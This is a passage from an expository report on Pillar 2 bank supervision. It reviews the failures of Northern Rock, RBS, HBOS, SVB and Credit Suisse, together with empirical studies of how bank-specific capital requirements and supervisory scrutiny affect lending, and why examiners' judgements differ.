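### Northern Rock and the change of system

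The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised all three British banks. Before Basel II, it set an individual capital ratio for each bank. Under Pillar 2, it replaced this ratio with individual capital guidance, which it set after reviewing the bank's ICAAP. The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and HBOS submitted their first ICAAPs in early 2007, and the new guidance took effect at HBOS on 1 January 2008. By then both banks had already made most of the loans and acquisitions that later caused them to fail.

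Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, collapsed during this change. Its depositors queued to withdraw their money from 14 to 17 September 2007, in the first run on a British retail bank since Victorian times. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* blamed the directors for a "reckless business model" that relied too heavily on wholesale funding, which is money borrowed from investors and other institutions. When those lenders stopped lending, Northern Rock needed cash, which a capital requirement does not provide.

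Northern Rock's failure is evidence about neglectful supervision more than about Pillar 2, because the FSA had not been watching the bank closely. About eighteen months before the run, an FSA panel put Northern Rock on the lightest supervisory regime and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. The FSA's internal auditors later examined its supervision of the bank from January 2005 to August 2007. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, accepted that this supervision had fallen below an acceptable standard, but said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome (quoted in Langton (2008), *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*).

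### RBS and the 96% confidence level

RBS had calculated its capital needs at a confidence level of 96%, which prepares a bank for the worst year in 25. Other British banks almost always used 99.5% to 99.9%. At 96%, the imaginary bank would calculate its risk as €340 million instead of €600 million.

RBS had used a lower confidence level, which made its capital need look smaller, so supervisors asked it to redo the calculation at 99.9%. The capital it needed on top of Pillar 1 rose from £4 billion to £7.1 billion, according to the FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011). The supervisors decided not to impose the higher figure because it was far above what other banks faced, and they would have had to explain why the FSA had "so massively underestimated" the effect of RBS's risks under the old rules.

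In September 2007 the FSA instead set interim guidance of 110% of the Pillar 1 requirement plus £1.7 billion. It intended this to be strict enough to make RBS improve its ICAAP, and planned to set final guidance within six months. A month later an internal RBS paper placed the interim figure at the lower end of what the market expected for British banks, so it cannot have put much pressure on RBS to improve. The FSA never set the final guidance, because its senior managers prioritised more urgent worries about RBS's capital. City AM's *RBS Report* noted that the FSA later proposed making the interim requirement tougher than normal when a bank's own shortcomings delay its guidance.

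The review also left out the largest upcoming risk, RBS's planned purchase of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO with two partners. The FSA assessed RBS as it stood that summer, and the takeover went through in October 2007. RBS paid for most of its share with debt, much of it short-term, and its capital ratios fell.

On 3 April 2008 RBS told the FSA that its total capital ratio had probably dropped to 9.01%, just below its guidance of 9.10%. A board paper the month before had forecast more than 11%, partly because RBS assumed that the FSA would approve new models that cut its risk-weighted assets by £62 billion. RBS later concluded that it had not fallen below the guidance. The FSA thought it had, but its supervisors never established the final figure.

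The guidance led the FSA's chief executive to demand that RBS commit in writing to raising capital, and the bank raised £12 billion from its shareholders, more than it had first proposed. At the end of June its Tier 1 ratio was the highest among its British peers. RBS still failed in October, and the government put in £45.5 billion.

The FSA concluded that insisting on the additional £3.1 billion might have made RBS raise money sooner but would not have saved it. That seems right, given how much the bank eventually needed. The FSA estimated that RBS's CET1 ratio at the end of 2007 was only about 2% under the later Basel III definition. Pillar 1's minimum requirements had let the bank operate with far too little high-quality capital, and a Pillar 2 add-on meant to fill gaps in those requirements could not make up the shortfall. The FSA had also promised not to use Pillar 2 to "claw back" reductions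 in requirements that came from Basel II.

### HBOS and its largest borrowers

The FSA thought HBOS's first ICAAP was one of the better ones and covered everything supervisors expected to see. But figures in *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), a report by the FSA's successors, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the PRA, imply that HBOS thought it needed about £20.1 billion of capital. That was about £2.2 billion less than Pillar 1 alone required, even though an ICAAP covers more risks than Pillar 1.

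The FSA set HBOS's capital guidance at £24.3 billion, but its own review had gaps. HBOS had lent more than £1 billion to each of ten corporate borrowers, and £2.3 billion to the largest. The FSA scored concentration with a simple matrix, which produced an add-on only because HBOS lent mainly in the United Kingdom. A panel then added an amount for commercial property but nothing for the large individual loans, and the total add-on came to £0.8 billion. If the largest borrower had defaulted and HBOS had recovered half the money, it would have lost £1.15 billion.

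The FSA also did not review credit risk separately, because HBOS was applying to use its own credit models under Pillar 1 and specialists were already checking those. But the specialists were testing whether HBOS could build sound models, and generally did not look at individual loan files. Another £125 billion of exposures, mostly related to property, stayed outside the models because the FSA had doubts about them. As a result, much of the riskiest lending was not examined in either review.

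The FSA found HBOS's recession scenario too mild and added £500 million. It postponed a closer look at the steps HBOS said it would take in a crisis, such as cutting back on lending. By the time the panel met in November 2007, HBOS was already trying those steps and finding them harder than expected.

The FSA had been tougher with HBOS a few years earlier. In January 2004 it raised the bank's individual ratio from 9% to 9.5%, told the chief executive that the bank's controls were behind the industry's, and had the accounting firm PwC review its risk management. PwC found that the system was generally working well, although its report did not mention any testing of how the bank handled specific risks. In December the FSA lowered the ratio back to 9%, relying on HBOS to finish the improvements.

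The ratio then stayed at 9% for three years while HBOS took on more risk and spent £2.5 billion buying back its shares. The FCA and PRA found no sign that supervisors had considered changing the ratio. Supervisors are meant to check that such repairs have worked before they remove the extra capital. At HBOS they removed it partly on trust, and so gave up their means of putting pressure on the bank.

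HBOS's new capital guidance was equivalent to a ratio of 8.7%, slightly below the old 9%. Relative to Pillar 1, it was lower than the guidance for RBS, whose ICAAP document was much worse. Both banks failed in October 2008. HBOS's immediate problem was a lack of cash, but the FCA and PRA explain that this was largely because lenders doubted its solvency. More capital and better loans could have made that run less likely, even though capital is not cash.

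### Two failures in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lent to American technology companies and took their deposits. It did not submit a European-style ICAAP, but it had its own models of liquidity and interest rate risk, and the Federal Reserve published an unusual amount of its correspondence with the bank. Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, draws on this correspondence and on the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026).

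SVB had quadrupled in size within a few years and put much of the money into long-dated bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. As rates rose, it also gave up its hedges against such losses. Like the imaginary bank, SVB had hidden losses, but on a larger scale. It classed most of the bonds as ones it would hold to maturity, so the losses did not reduce its capital ratios, which stayed well above the minimum. At the end of 2022 it reported $15 billion of equity, but with its securities valued at market prices, its equity would have been minus $3 billion.

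When SVB's own models produced bad results for liquidity and interest rate risk, the bank changed their assumptions and carried on as before. "A redder flag for supervisors is hard to imagine," Tarullo writes, yet supervisors did not respond quickly or firmly. In July 2022 SVB's internal stress test showed that it held too few liquid assets to get through a month of stress. Managers described the shortfall as "operational" rather than "real", and supervisors took no action. They had concentrated on SVB's process for managing liquidity and paid much less attention to how little liquidity it had.

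About 94% of SVB's deposits were above the government insurance limit, compared with about 45% across the industry. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and SVB expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, when regulators closed it. SVB would have needed $18 billion more capital just to bring its equity, after hidden losses, back to the level it had reported. Requiring it to keep its hedges would probably have been a much cheaper way to limit those losses.

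Supervisors had found many problems at Credit Suisse before it failed. In a December 2023 report, the Swiss regulator FINMA said it had carried out 108 on-site inspections of the bank between 2018 and 2022 and identified 382 points for it to correct. FINMA had also opened enforcement proceedings and imposed capital measures. After years of scandals and losses, clients began withdrawing money on a large scale in autumn 2022, although the bank still had a CET1 ratio of about 14% at the end of that year. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS. FINMA argued that it had reached the limits of its legal powers and asked for new ones, including the power to fine banks.

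### Where the reviews broke down

| Bank | Risk missing from the assessment or review | Risk seen but understated | Weakness found but not fixed | Run that capital alone could not stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock | Supervisors rarely looked | | | Yes |
| RBS | ABN AMRO takeover | Losses estimated at 96% confidence | Higher figure calculated, not imposed | In part |
| HBOS | Large individual loans | Recession scenario | Weak controls, known since 2004 | In part |
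| SVB | | Interest rate and liquidity risk | Failed liquidity test | Yes |
| Credit Suisse | | | Hundreds of points to correct | Yes |

In four of the five cases, supervisors had found an important weakness but had not got the bank to fix it in time. This weakens the case for reforms that aim mainly at better assessments. Supervisors would have learned little from a more candid ICAAP from RBS that they had not already worked out. At HBOS, however, a closer look at the loans might have changed their minds.

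These cases cannot show how often supervision fails, because outsiders mostly learn what happened in a review when a bank collapses. If supervisors persuade a bank to drop a dangerous business, nobody publishes a report. Unfixed weaknesses are also common at banks that survive, as the ECB's thousands of open measures show, so a long list of them is a poor predictor of failure.

Hindsight distorts the accounts too. Tarullo points out that a difficult but reasonable decision looks foolish once the outcome is known. Reviewers also choose what to publish and may want to protect colleagues or their institution. The FSA wrote the report on its own supervision of RBS, and judged the interim guidance reasonable because Pillar 2 was new and other banks had received similar treatment. That judgment may be fair to the individual supervisors, but the similar treatment of other banks suggests that the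 weakness went well beyond RBS.

Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic, three of the 25 largest American banks, failed within weeks of each other. Tarullo still sees this as a sign that supervision does not reliably catch serious weaknesses at banks that comply with the rules. This is a reasonable inference about the United States in 2023, but one cluster of failures is a small sample, and contagion from the first two probably caused the third.

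### Tarullo's diagnosis and remedies

Tarullo thinks American supervisors lack a clear purpose. Regulators cannot observe a bank's risk of failure directly, so they set rules for things they can observe, such as capital. In his view, the supervisor's job is to find where a bank obeys those rules but is riskier than regulators intended. Silicon Valley Bank is an obvious example. He also thinks supervisors should not quietly raise the requirements.

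He doubts that they can do this consistently. In good times, hardly anyone wants banks to lend less. When American regulators proposed guidance on commercial property lending in 2006, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. Over 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many with large losses on such loans. The work has also become harder. The combined assets of the five largest bank holding companies rose from about $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by only about 50% between 2001 and 2022.

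Oversight of the supervisors is also lopsided. A bank can complain to their superiors or to Congress if it thinks they are too harsh, but outsiders may not find out for years if they are too lenient. Many critics blame leniency on supervisors' hopes of a well-paid job at a bank. Tarullo finds this unconvincing as a general explanation, partly because banks have reason to hire rigorous people. He puts more weight on how agencies manage their staff. Senior officials cannot easily check a supervisor's judgement, so they try to standardise the work, which discourages the judgement that supervision exists to provide. Banks then face needless demands while supervisors miss serious risks. This resembles Power's argument about procedures displacing judgement, and it fits the attention SVB's supervisors gave to process.

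American regulators have since told supervisors to concentrate on material financial risks, which answers part of the criticism. But under a November 2025 rule change, a large bank can count as "well managed" despite deficient governance and controls if its capital and liquidity ratings are satisfactory. Tarullo objects that healthy ratios can hide the problems supervisors are supposed to find.

He expects modest reforms to help only slightly, and thinks some of the more ambitious existing proposals would fail for practical reasons. His best hope is that supervisors will eventually use AI, which banks are already adopting in their risk management, to make up for gaps in expertise and to make supervision easier to monitor. Software that read every loan file might well have detected HBOS's dependence on a few large borrowers. It would have helped less at RBS, where supervisors already had the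 £7.1 billion figure and chose a lower one.

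## Whether bank-specific capital requirements change lending and risk-taking

Accounts of failed banks describe what supervisors did not do. Economists have studied large numbers of ordinary banks over many years to learn what happens when supervisors raise a bank's capital requirement.

This is difficult because supervisors give higher add-ons to banks they consider riskier. Bobeică and Oprică found that euro area P2Rs move with the bank's overall risk score and with supervisors' opinion of its business model. Suppose the imaginary bank's property loans go bad, its supervisor raises its P2R by one percentage point, and it lends less the following year. The add-on may have caused the cut, but a bank with bad property loans would probably have lent less anyway, and property developers in a slump may not want to borrow. Comparing banks with high and low add-ons could even suggest that add-ons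 make banks fail, because the banks with high add-ons were riskier to begin with.

A convincing study therefore needs to use changes in capital requirements that are largely unrelated to a bank's lending prospects, and to control for demand for loans from the bank's customers.

### British banks before the crisis

The FSA's trigger ratios come close to meeting the first condition, because the FSA rarely changed them in response to a bank's recent troubles. That was a questionable way to supervise, but it helps researchers because a change in a bank's trigger was probably not a reaction to how its loans were doing.

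Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) use 132 such changes between 1998 and 2007 in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, the published version of their working paper. Their data cover 104 banks under the FSA's regime, 48 of them British-owned and 56 subsidiaries of foreign banks. They study only lending to non-financial companies. To control for demand for loans, they use employment growth in 14 sectors, weighted by how much each bank lent to each sector.

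They estimate that when the FSA raised a bank's requirement by one percentage point, the bank's lending growth fell by 5.7 to 8 percentage points over about a year. A bank whose lending would have grown by 10% would have grown it by only 2% to 4%. They find no significant link between changes in requirements and the amount of capital banks held, so banks seem to have adjusted mainly by holding fewer assets.

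Suppose the imaginary bank, with its €600 million of capital and €4 billion of risk-weighted assets, has lent €3 billion to companies. A one-percentage-point rise in its requirement means €40 million more capital. On the British estimates, it would end the year with €171 million to €240 million less in company loans than it would otherwise have had. To raise its ratio from 15% to 16% without any new capital, it would have to cut its risk-weighted assets by €250 million. The upper estimate is therefore roughly what one would expect if the bank met the whole increase by shrinking.

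The study includes several checks on whether the FSA was responding to the quality of banks' loans. Past and future write-offs did not predict changes in the triggers, and adding them to the calculation altered the estimates only slightly. The study acknowledges that these checks cannot definitively rule the problem out. A higher trigger also sometimes came with other supervisory action. At HBOS in 2004, for example, it came with criticism of the bank's controls and a review by PwC. A bank facing such criticism might slow its lending while it repaired its systems, and the estimates would count that slowdown as an effect of capital.

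### Lending that moved to foreign branches

A foreign bank could operate in Britain through a subsidiary or a branch. The FSA set capital requirements for subsidiaries, which are separate companies, and its requirements averaged about 11% across the banks it regulated. A branch is legally part of its parent, so the regulator in the parent's home country set the requirement, typically at 8%. Branches could therefore lend more cheaply than FSA-regulated banks when the FSA tightened its requirements.

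Aiyar and colleagues tested whether 173 branches lent more when higher triggers led FSA-regulated banks to lend less. For each branch, they identified the regulated banks that lent to the same sectors and isolated the change in those banks' lending caused by their triggers. When higher triggers reduced the regulated banks' lending growth by one percentage point, the branch's lending growth rose by about three points.

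That sounds as if branches more than made up for the cut, but they were much smaller. The average regulated bank lent £9.5 billion a quarter and the average branch £630 million. Allowing for the larger number of branches, the share of the cut that they replaced was:

3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 0.33

About a third of the lending moved to branches. The authors regard this as a lower bound on how much lending moved elsewhere, since companies could also borrow from lenders abroad or sell bonds. Their preliminary work suggested that banking groups with both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain moved loans from the subsidiary to the branch, and that these branches gained more lending than unrelated branches did. In those cases, the same group kept the loans but held less capital against them.

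Whether this counts as a failure depends on the aim. The FSA set triggers to protect individual banks, and a bank that gives up a loan no longer bears its risk, even if another lender makes the loan. If the aim is to reduce risky lending across the economy, a third of the effect disappeared. The ECB has less trouble with branches, because a large French bank's branch in Germany belongs to a bank that the ECB also supervises. But it does not set capital requirements for investment funds that lend to companies, or for buyers of corporate bonds.

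### Belgian firms with two banks

The British study accounts for demand only roughly, since two firms in the same sector may want very different amounts of credit. Researchers with records of individual loans can account for it better. *Bank Capital (Requirements) and Credit Supply* (De Jonghe, Dewachter and Ongena, 2016) studies the Pillar 2 requirements that the National Bank of Belgium set before the ECB took over in November 2014. The National Bank told each bank its requirement privately near the end of the year and applied it from 1 January. The paper matches these requirements with a register of credit to Belgian companies from 2012 to 2015.

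They mainly compare banks lending to the same firm in the same quarter. If a brewery's credit grows more slowly at the bank with the higher requirement, the brewery's need for money cannot explain the difference. They measure the credit each bank made available, whether or not the firm drew on it. The sample contains just over a million observations and 64,183 firms that borrowed from more than one bank.

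Higher requirements reduced credit, but not by much. When a bank's requirement was 1.5 percentage points higher, the firm's credit from that bank grew by 0.19 percentage points less per quarter. If the bank's capital ratio also rose by 1.5 points, keeping its margin above the requirement the same, the reduction was 0.39 points. For the imaginary bank, a one-point increase would mean about €15 million less in company loans after a year, or €31 million if it kept its margin. Even the larger figure is less than a fifth of the lowest British estimate.

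The difference could have several causes. Belgian banks had an average of 3.7 percentage points of capital above their requirements, so many could meet a higher requirement without changing anything. British banks could eventually lose their licences if they fell below their triggers, so they may have reacted more strongly. The Belgian study also compared different banks' lending to the same firm, which removes differences in demand that may have been counted as an effect of capital in the British study.

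The Belgian estimates rely on firms that borrowed from two or more banks, which were only about a fifth of all firms and tended to be larger. A second analysis included all 317,000 or so firms, comparing single-bank borrowers with others of similar size in the same sector and district. Its estimates were about as large, but some were no longer statistically significant. The method also does not account for why the supervisor raised a requirement. If the National Bank did so because a bank's loans were deteriorating, the bank may have had its own reasons to lend less, in which case the true effect would be even smaller than the estimate.

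The effect on lending varied widely between banks. A one-point increase in a bank's capital requirement reduced quarterly credit growth by 0.25 points at the smallest banks and by 0.075 points at the largest. The least profitable banks reduced their credit growth by 0.35 points, while the most profitable banks did not reduce theirs, presumably because they could build capital from their earnings. This is awkward for supervisors because less profitable banks are among those most likely to receive a higher add-on.

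### Relief in the pandemic and headroom since

In March 2020 supervisors eased capital requirements. The ECB allowed banks to operate below their P2G and brought forward the rule that lets them meet part of their P2R with capital other than CET1. Several countries also released buffers. *How to release capital requirements during a pandemic?* (Couaillier, Reghezza and colleagues, 2022) compares these measures using more than six million observations of companies that borrowed from several euro area banks.

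A release of requirements and buffers equal to 1% of risk-weighted assets raised lending by between 1.2% and 2.7%, which would be €36 million to €81 million for the imaginary bank. Permission to go below the guidance had no detectable effect, although it potentially freed twice as much capital on average (1.4% of risk-weighted assets, against 0.7%).

This episode makes it easier to infer the effect of capital requirements, because the relief did not depend on a new judgement of each bank's risk. How much a bank gained depended on the country's buffers and on how much spare Additional Tier 1 and Tier 2 capital it already had. But the study combines the P2R change with the release of buffers, so the result does not isolate the effect of Pillar 2. The study also had to account for government loan guarantees and cheap central bank funding, which explained most of the growth in lending at the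 time.

The paper gives several possible reasons why the guidance made no difference. Falling below it had never triggered automatic limits on dividends, so waiving the consequences gave banks little. Banks also did not know how soon they would have to rebuild the capital. Much of the surge in lending was over by the end of July, when the ECB told them they would have until at least the end of 2022. These explanations leave open whether banks had paid little attention to the guidance all along or took it so seriously that they would not go below it even with permission. The result is also open to dispute, since other research on the same relief found that lifting the guidance did increase lending.

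Since then, most large banks have had so much spare capital that changes in requirements may matter less. In *Differentiated deleveraging*, a working paper from the Dutch central bank, Bun and Cuijpers (2026) collected the published requirements of 94 large European banks from the end of 2014 to mid-2025. The average CET1 ratio was 17.7%, and the average requirement, including buffers, was 9.8%. When a requirement rose, banks mostly let their spare capital shrink. After accounting for banks' actual capital ratios, Bun and Cuijpers found no clear change in the volume of lending.

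A one-percentage-point increase in a bank's requirement was associated with a small increase in the interest rate on new loans, about 0.09 percentage points, or €900 a year on a loan of €1 million. Rates on existing loans did not clearly change.

The finding on loan volumes is uncertain. The central estimate is that a one-point increase in the requirement reduces the size of a loan portfolio by 0.3% within half a year, but the standard error implies a range from a cut of about 3% to an increase of more than 2%. The study dated requirements from when they took effect, so a bank that adjusted as soon as it heard the decision would appear not to have reacted. According to the study, the results may not apply to smaller banks or to a crisis in which capital falls close to the minimum. It is too early to study lending under the ECB's new method of setting the P2R.

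### Less lending, safer lending and a better ratio

Neither a smaller loan book nor a higher capital ratio necessarily makes a bank safer. The imaginary bank can get from 15% to 16% in several ways. It can issue €40 million of shares, which better protects depositors against losses. It can let €250 million of business loans expire, which leaves the same capital to cover fewer loans, but some customers may have to look for loans elsewhere. It can replace the same amount of business loans with government bonds that have a risk weight of zero. Or it can find a more favourable way to calculate its capital or risk weights, which changes only the ratio.

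The European Banking Authority's 2011 capital exercise applied a common requirement to a group of banks, whereas under Pillar 2 supervisors assess each bank's risks individually. A bank's inclusion in the exercise was therefore weaker evidence that supervisors were worried about that bank in particular. *Bank Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2018) matched the banks in the exercise with similar ones outside it. The banks in the exercise raised their capital ratios by reducing risk-weighted assets, without increasing their equity. They lent less to companies and households, and firms that got more of their credit from these banks had slower growth in assets, investment and sales.

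A follow-up paper, *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2020), found that banks had also used their freedom in calculating regulatory capital to inflate their ratios, without a matching increase in book equity or a reduction in risk. This was more common in countries where credit was likely to tighten, which Gropp and colleagues take as a sign that national authorities were helping their own banks meet a European requirement. A supervisor who sets an add-on for one bank should be able to make such inflation harder, but only by checking how the bank raised its ratio.

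| Study | Volume of lending | Riskiness of lending | How the capital ratio changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiyar and colleagues, Britain | Large fall | Not measured | Fewer assets, no clear rise in capital |
| De Jonghe and colleagues, Belgium | Small fall | Larger cuts for riskier firms | Some shift from mortgages and term loans to lending between banks |
| Couaillier and colleagues, pandemic relief | Rise after release | No extra credit to firms already in difficulty | Requirements fell |
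| Bun and Cuijpers, large European banks | No clear effect | No clear effect of requirements | Banks used up headroom |
| Gropp and colleagues, 2011 exercise | Fall | No reduction in bank risk, according to the follow-up | Fewer risk-weighted assets and inflated capital |

The Belgian study offers the best evidence in the table that higher requirements make lending safer. Banks with higher requirements cut credit more to firms with high debts or weak finances. But they also cut credit more to large and long-established firms, and less to firms that paid high interest rates. The banks seem to have been partly acting cautiously and partly trying to free up capital quickly while protecting profits.

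Bun and Cuijpers found a similar pattern for banks' actual capital ratios. As a bank's ratio rose, its riskiest portfolios tended to shrink, and its risk-weighted assets fell by more than its total lending did. They think banks were mainly dropping riskier borrowers, though they cannot rule out that some were just finding ways to lower their risk weights. The pattern concerns the capital banks chose to hold, so it would support Pillar 2 only if higher requirements led banks to hold more capital. In the same data, higher requirements mostly did not have that effect.

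### Closer supervision without more capital

A supervisor who sets a capital add-on also asks the bank questions, inspects its loan files and tells its board what is wrong. Some researchers have tried to measure the effect of this scrutiny separately from that of the add-on.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used the fact that the Federal Reserve supervises banks through regional districts. Supervisors pay particular attention to the largest banks in each district. A bank that ranks among the top five in one district might not do so in another where the other banks are bigger. According to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, a top-five bank gets 15% to 50% more hours of supervision than a bank of similar size outside the top five.

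The authors matched such banks with each other. Those that received more attention had less risky loans, and their results were less volatile and suffered less when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. Shareholders received lower returns, but Liberty Street Economics (2016) reported that the returns were also steadier and that the reduction was in proportion to the lower risk. This is a better outcome than most of the studies of capital found, since the banks became safer with no sign of slower growth.

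Byambaa, Hirtle and Kovner (2020) found that the benefits also depended on the economy, with differences between the two groups appearing mainly in recessions. A study limited to good years could therefore wrongly conclude that close supervision has no benefit. The same caution applies to the European evidence from after 2014, when most banks had plenty of capital.

A bank that is prominent in its district may still differ from its same-size match elsewhere, for example in its local economy or its relations with politicians. All the banks also had some supervision, so the comparison measures the value of extra supervisory hours, not of supervision as a whole.

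European evidence comes from the 2016 stress test, in which supervisors questioned banks about their results. In *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test*, Kok, Müller and colleagues (2023) found that banks that took part afterwards reduced their credit risk relative to banks that did not. They also had confidential records of how often supervisors and banks were in contact during the test, how long the exchanges lasted and how much was potentially at stake. The reduction was larger at banks that had faced more intrusive questioning.

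Neither higher capital charges resulting from the test nor the publication of its results had a similar effect. This agrees with the Basel Committee's view that capital is no substitute for better risk management. However, the ECB uses stress tests mainly to set non-binding guidance, so the finding may not hold for a binding P2R. Supervisors also choose which banks to question hardest, probably those with doubtful figures, and those banks may have had more risk to reduce.

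The study also found that scrutiny worked only where the bank already had a strong culture of risk management. That is plausible, because a bank needs competent people to turn a supervisor's question into a change in lending. But it means questioning is least effective at the banks that need it most. When SVB's managers saw their own bad liquidity results, they changed the assumptions, and more questions of the same kind might not have changed how they ran the bank.

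Banks sometimes change their behaviour before an inspection begins. In 2014, before taking over banks' supervision, the ECB carried out an asset quality review, a large check on the value of their loans and securities. Bobeică and Oprică report that Abbassi and co-authors found that banks reduced risk in both their securities and their lending ahead of the review.

This could be a powerful form of discipline that takes little effort, since the prospect of a review was enough to make banks act, or it could be window dressing. If the imaginary bank sells €100 million of risky bonds in the summer and buys similar ones after the inspectors leave, it has been safer for only a few months and has made the review less accurate. Either explanation would produce a reduction before the checks, so telling them apart requires looking at the bank's holdings a year or two later. A lasting change is more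 likely in loans than in securities, because a bank can buy back bonds in a day, but a company that lost its credit line may have found another lender by the time the bank wants it back.

### The failures that did not happen

These studies measure loans, interest rates, capital ratios and the riskiness of portfolios, all of which change often enough to analyse. None of them counts the bank failures Pillar 2 prevented, although its main purpose is to make failures less likely. Large banks seldom fail, and almost all of them are under some kind of supervisory review, so there is no obvious comparison group.

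Large banks fail so rarely that it is hard to tell from the number of failures whether supervisory review works. Suppose that 110 large banks would each have a 0.5% chance of failing in any year without review, and that review halves the risk. The expected number of failures over ten years would be 5.5 without review and 2.75 with it. But even if review had no effect, about one decade in five would have three or fewer failures by chance. A decade with three failures would therefore be weak evidence that review worked. Real failures also cluster, as in 2008 and 2023, which makes the count even less informative.

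Researchers can therefore estimate the lending an add-on prevents better than they can estimate its benefit. Even so, British and Belgian estimates of the lending lost to a one-point increase at the imaginary bank range from about €15 million to €240 million. The benefit might be nothing, or it might be one avoided rescue in twenty years, worth more than all the lost lending. The closest measure of that benefit is the finding that closely supervised American banks did better in recessions, but it concerns supervisors' time more than capital.

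The research also provides little evidence about qualitative measures, which are the improvements supervisors order banks to make. Economists can track a capital requirement because it is a number that changes on a known date. An instruction to improve the monitoring of property loans is much harder to compare across banks, and a bank may take years to carry it out.

The British data contain the clearest changes in requirements, but even they stop just before the financial crisis, the most important test. Aiyar and colleagues found that the average trigger had generally risen and fallen with economic growth, as it should if banks are to build up capital in good times. But after 2006 it fell while growth was speeding up, and in 2007 it reached 10.2%, its lowest point of the decade.

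## Why supervisors reach different judgements, and attempts to align them

A bank's capital requirement depends partly on who reviews the bank. Suppose a second bank is identical to the imaginary bank, with the same €4 billion of risk-weighted assets and the same loans to property developers, but has a different supervisory team. The first bank's team scores credit risk 3 and sets a P2R of 1.9%, or €76 million. The second bank's team expects the developers to refinance their debts without much trouble, so it scores credit risk 2 and sets a P2R of 1.5%, or €60 million.

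Variation in requirements is warranted when it reflects differences between the banks, and Pillar 2 exists to produce it. The €16 million gap between the twins is unwarranted, because only their supervisors differ. An outsider who saw the two published figures would conclude that the first bank was riskier, since the inspection reports that would show otherwise are confidential. Inconsistent supervision can also produce equal figures. If the twin had lent twice as much to developers, its lenient team might also have reached 1.9%, and the two requirements would match even though the twin was riskier.

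If 1.7% was right for both banks, the average requirement is correct, but one bank's requirement is €8 million too high and the other's is €8 million too low.

### Examiners who take turns at the same banks

To isolate unwarranted variation, a researcher needs different supervisors to judge the same bank. Under American law, examiners from a state banking department and a federal agency (the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, FDIC) have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks since the mid-1990s, usually every 12 or 18 months. They all rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on the same scale, called CAMELS after its six components: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

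*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; final version 2014) uses the rotations that took place from 1996 to 2010. Examiners take turns on a fixed schedule, so federal examiners should not systematically arrive when a bank is doing badly. If both groups judged alike, each would make about half of the rating changes.

| Banks | Downgrades made by federal examiners | Upgrades made by federal examiners |
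|---|---|---|
| Shared by the Federal Reserve and a state | 73% | 35% |
| Shared by the FDIC and a state | 60% | 46% |
| All | 62% | 45% |

Federal examiners made 69% of the downgrades to a 3 or worse, the ratings that bring much closer supervision. State examiners partly reversed the downgrades at their next visit, so a typical bank's rating moved up and down. Federal and state ratings differed most for management, where examiners have the most room for interpretation.

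Banks reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios in the periods after federal examinations. Some of these changes began shortly before the examiners arrived, which suggests that banks were preparing for the stricter examination. If so, the true difference between the two groups of examiners is probably larger than the ratings show.

This doesn't establish which group was right, because a state examiner might know the local borrowers better and see that a downgrade was unnecessary. But Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues also found that states with relatively lenient examiners had more bank failures, and that a wide gap between the two groups' ratings of a bank predicted later distress there. State examiners became more lenient when local unemployment was high, and where their departments had less money and fewer skilled staff. The researchers found no support for the theory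 that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Weak local economies could explain the leniency and some of the extra failures, but overall, state examiners seem more likely to have delayed action than to have drawn on better local knowledge.

Some defenders of the American system see the split between federal and state examiners as a useful "good cop/bad cop" routine, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute. They argue that a bank that fears the federal examiner may tell the state examiner more. This does not explain why state examiners would undo the federal downgrades, or why they would be most lenient in bad times.

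The study covers mostly small banks, and only those rated 1 or 2 at their last examination, because weaker banks leave the rotation. It therefore shows little about disagreement over large banks or banks already in trouble.

### Disagreement within one agency

Supervisors would still reach different judgements if a single agency did all the work. In *Noisy Experts?*, Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) studied 13,020 American bank examinations led by 2,272 people. They predicted each rating from the bank's accounts, its home state and the date, and found that many examiners consistently gave better or worse ratings than predicted, including examiners at the same agency.

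In the study's simulations, a healthy bank that would get a 2 if examiners used no discretion has a 4.2% chance at each examination of getting a 3 or worse, and a 5% chance of getting a 1, purely because of which examiner it draws. When a strict examiner alone made a bank's rating one point worse, its capital ratio rose by 24% of the typical level and its lending slowed sharply within a year. Unpredictability also had an effect a little like an unintended capital add-on. Banks in states with unpredictable examiners held more capital and lent more cautiously than similar banks elsewhere, apparently in case they drew a strict one.

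Much of the disagreement came from how examiners combined the six component scores. On average, management counted for about half of the overall rating, and examiners differed in how much weight they gave to more objective matters such as capital. Two examiners could therefore agree on all six component scores and still give the bank different overall ratings.

### From national practices to common guidelines

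Supervisory review in Europe differed by country because, before 2014, EU law largely let each country choose its own method. Britain's regulator often kept a bank's requirement unchanged for years, while Belgium's central bank set a new one each year. Banks in different countries also disagreed about the purpose of the ICAAP.

This was awkward for cross-border banks. Their supervisors meet in a group called a college and try to agree on capital requirements for the parent and its subsidiaries. If the home supervisor wants an add-on of 1.5% for a subsidiary and the local supervisor wants 2.5%, they first have to work out whether they disagree about how risky the bank is or only about how to measure the risk.

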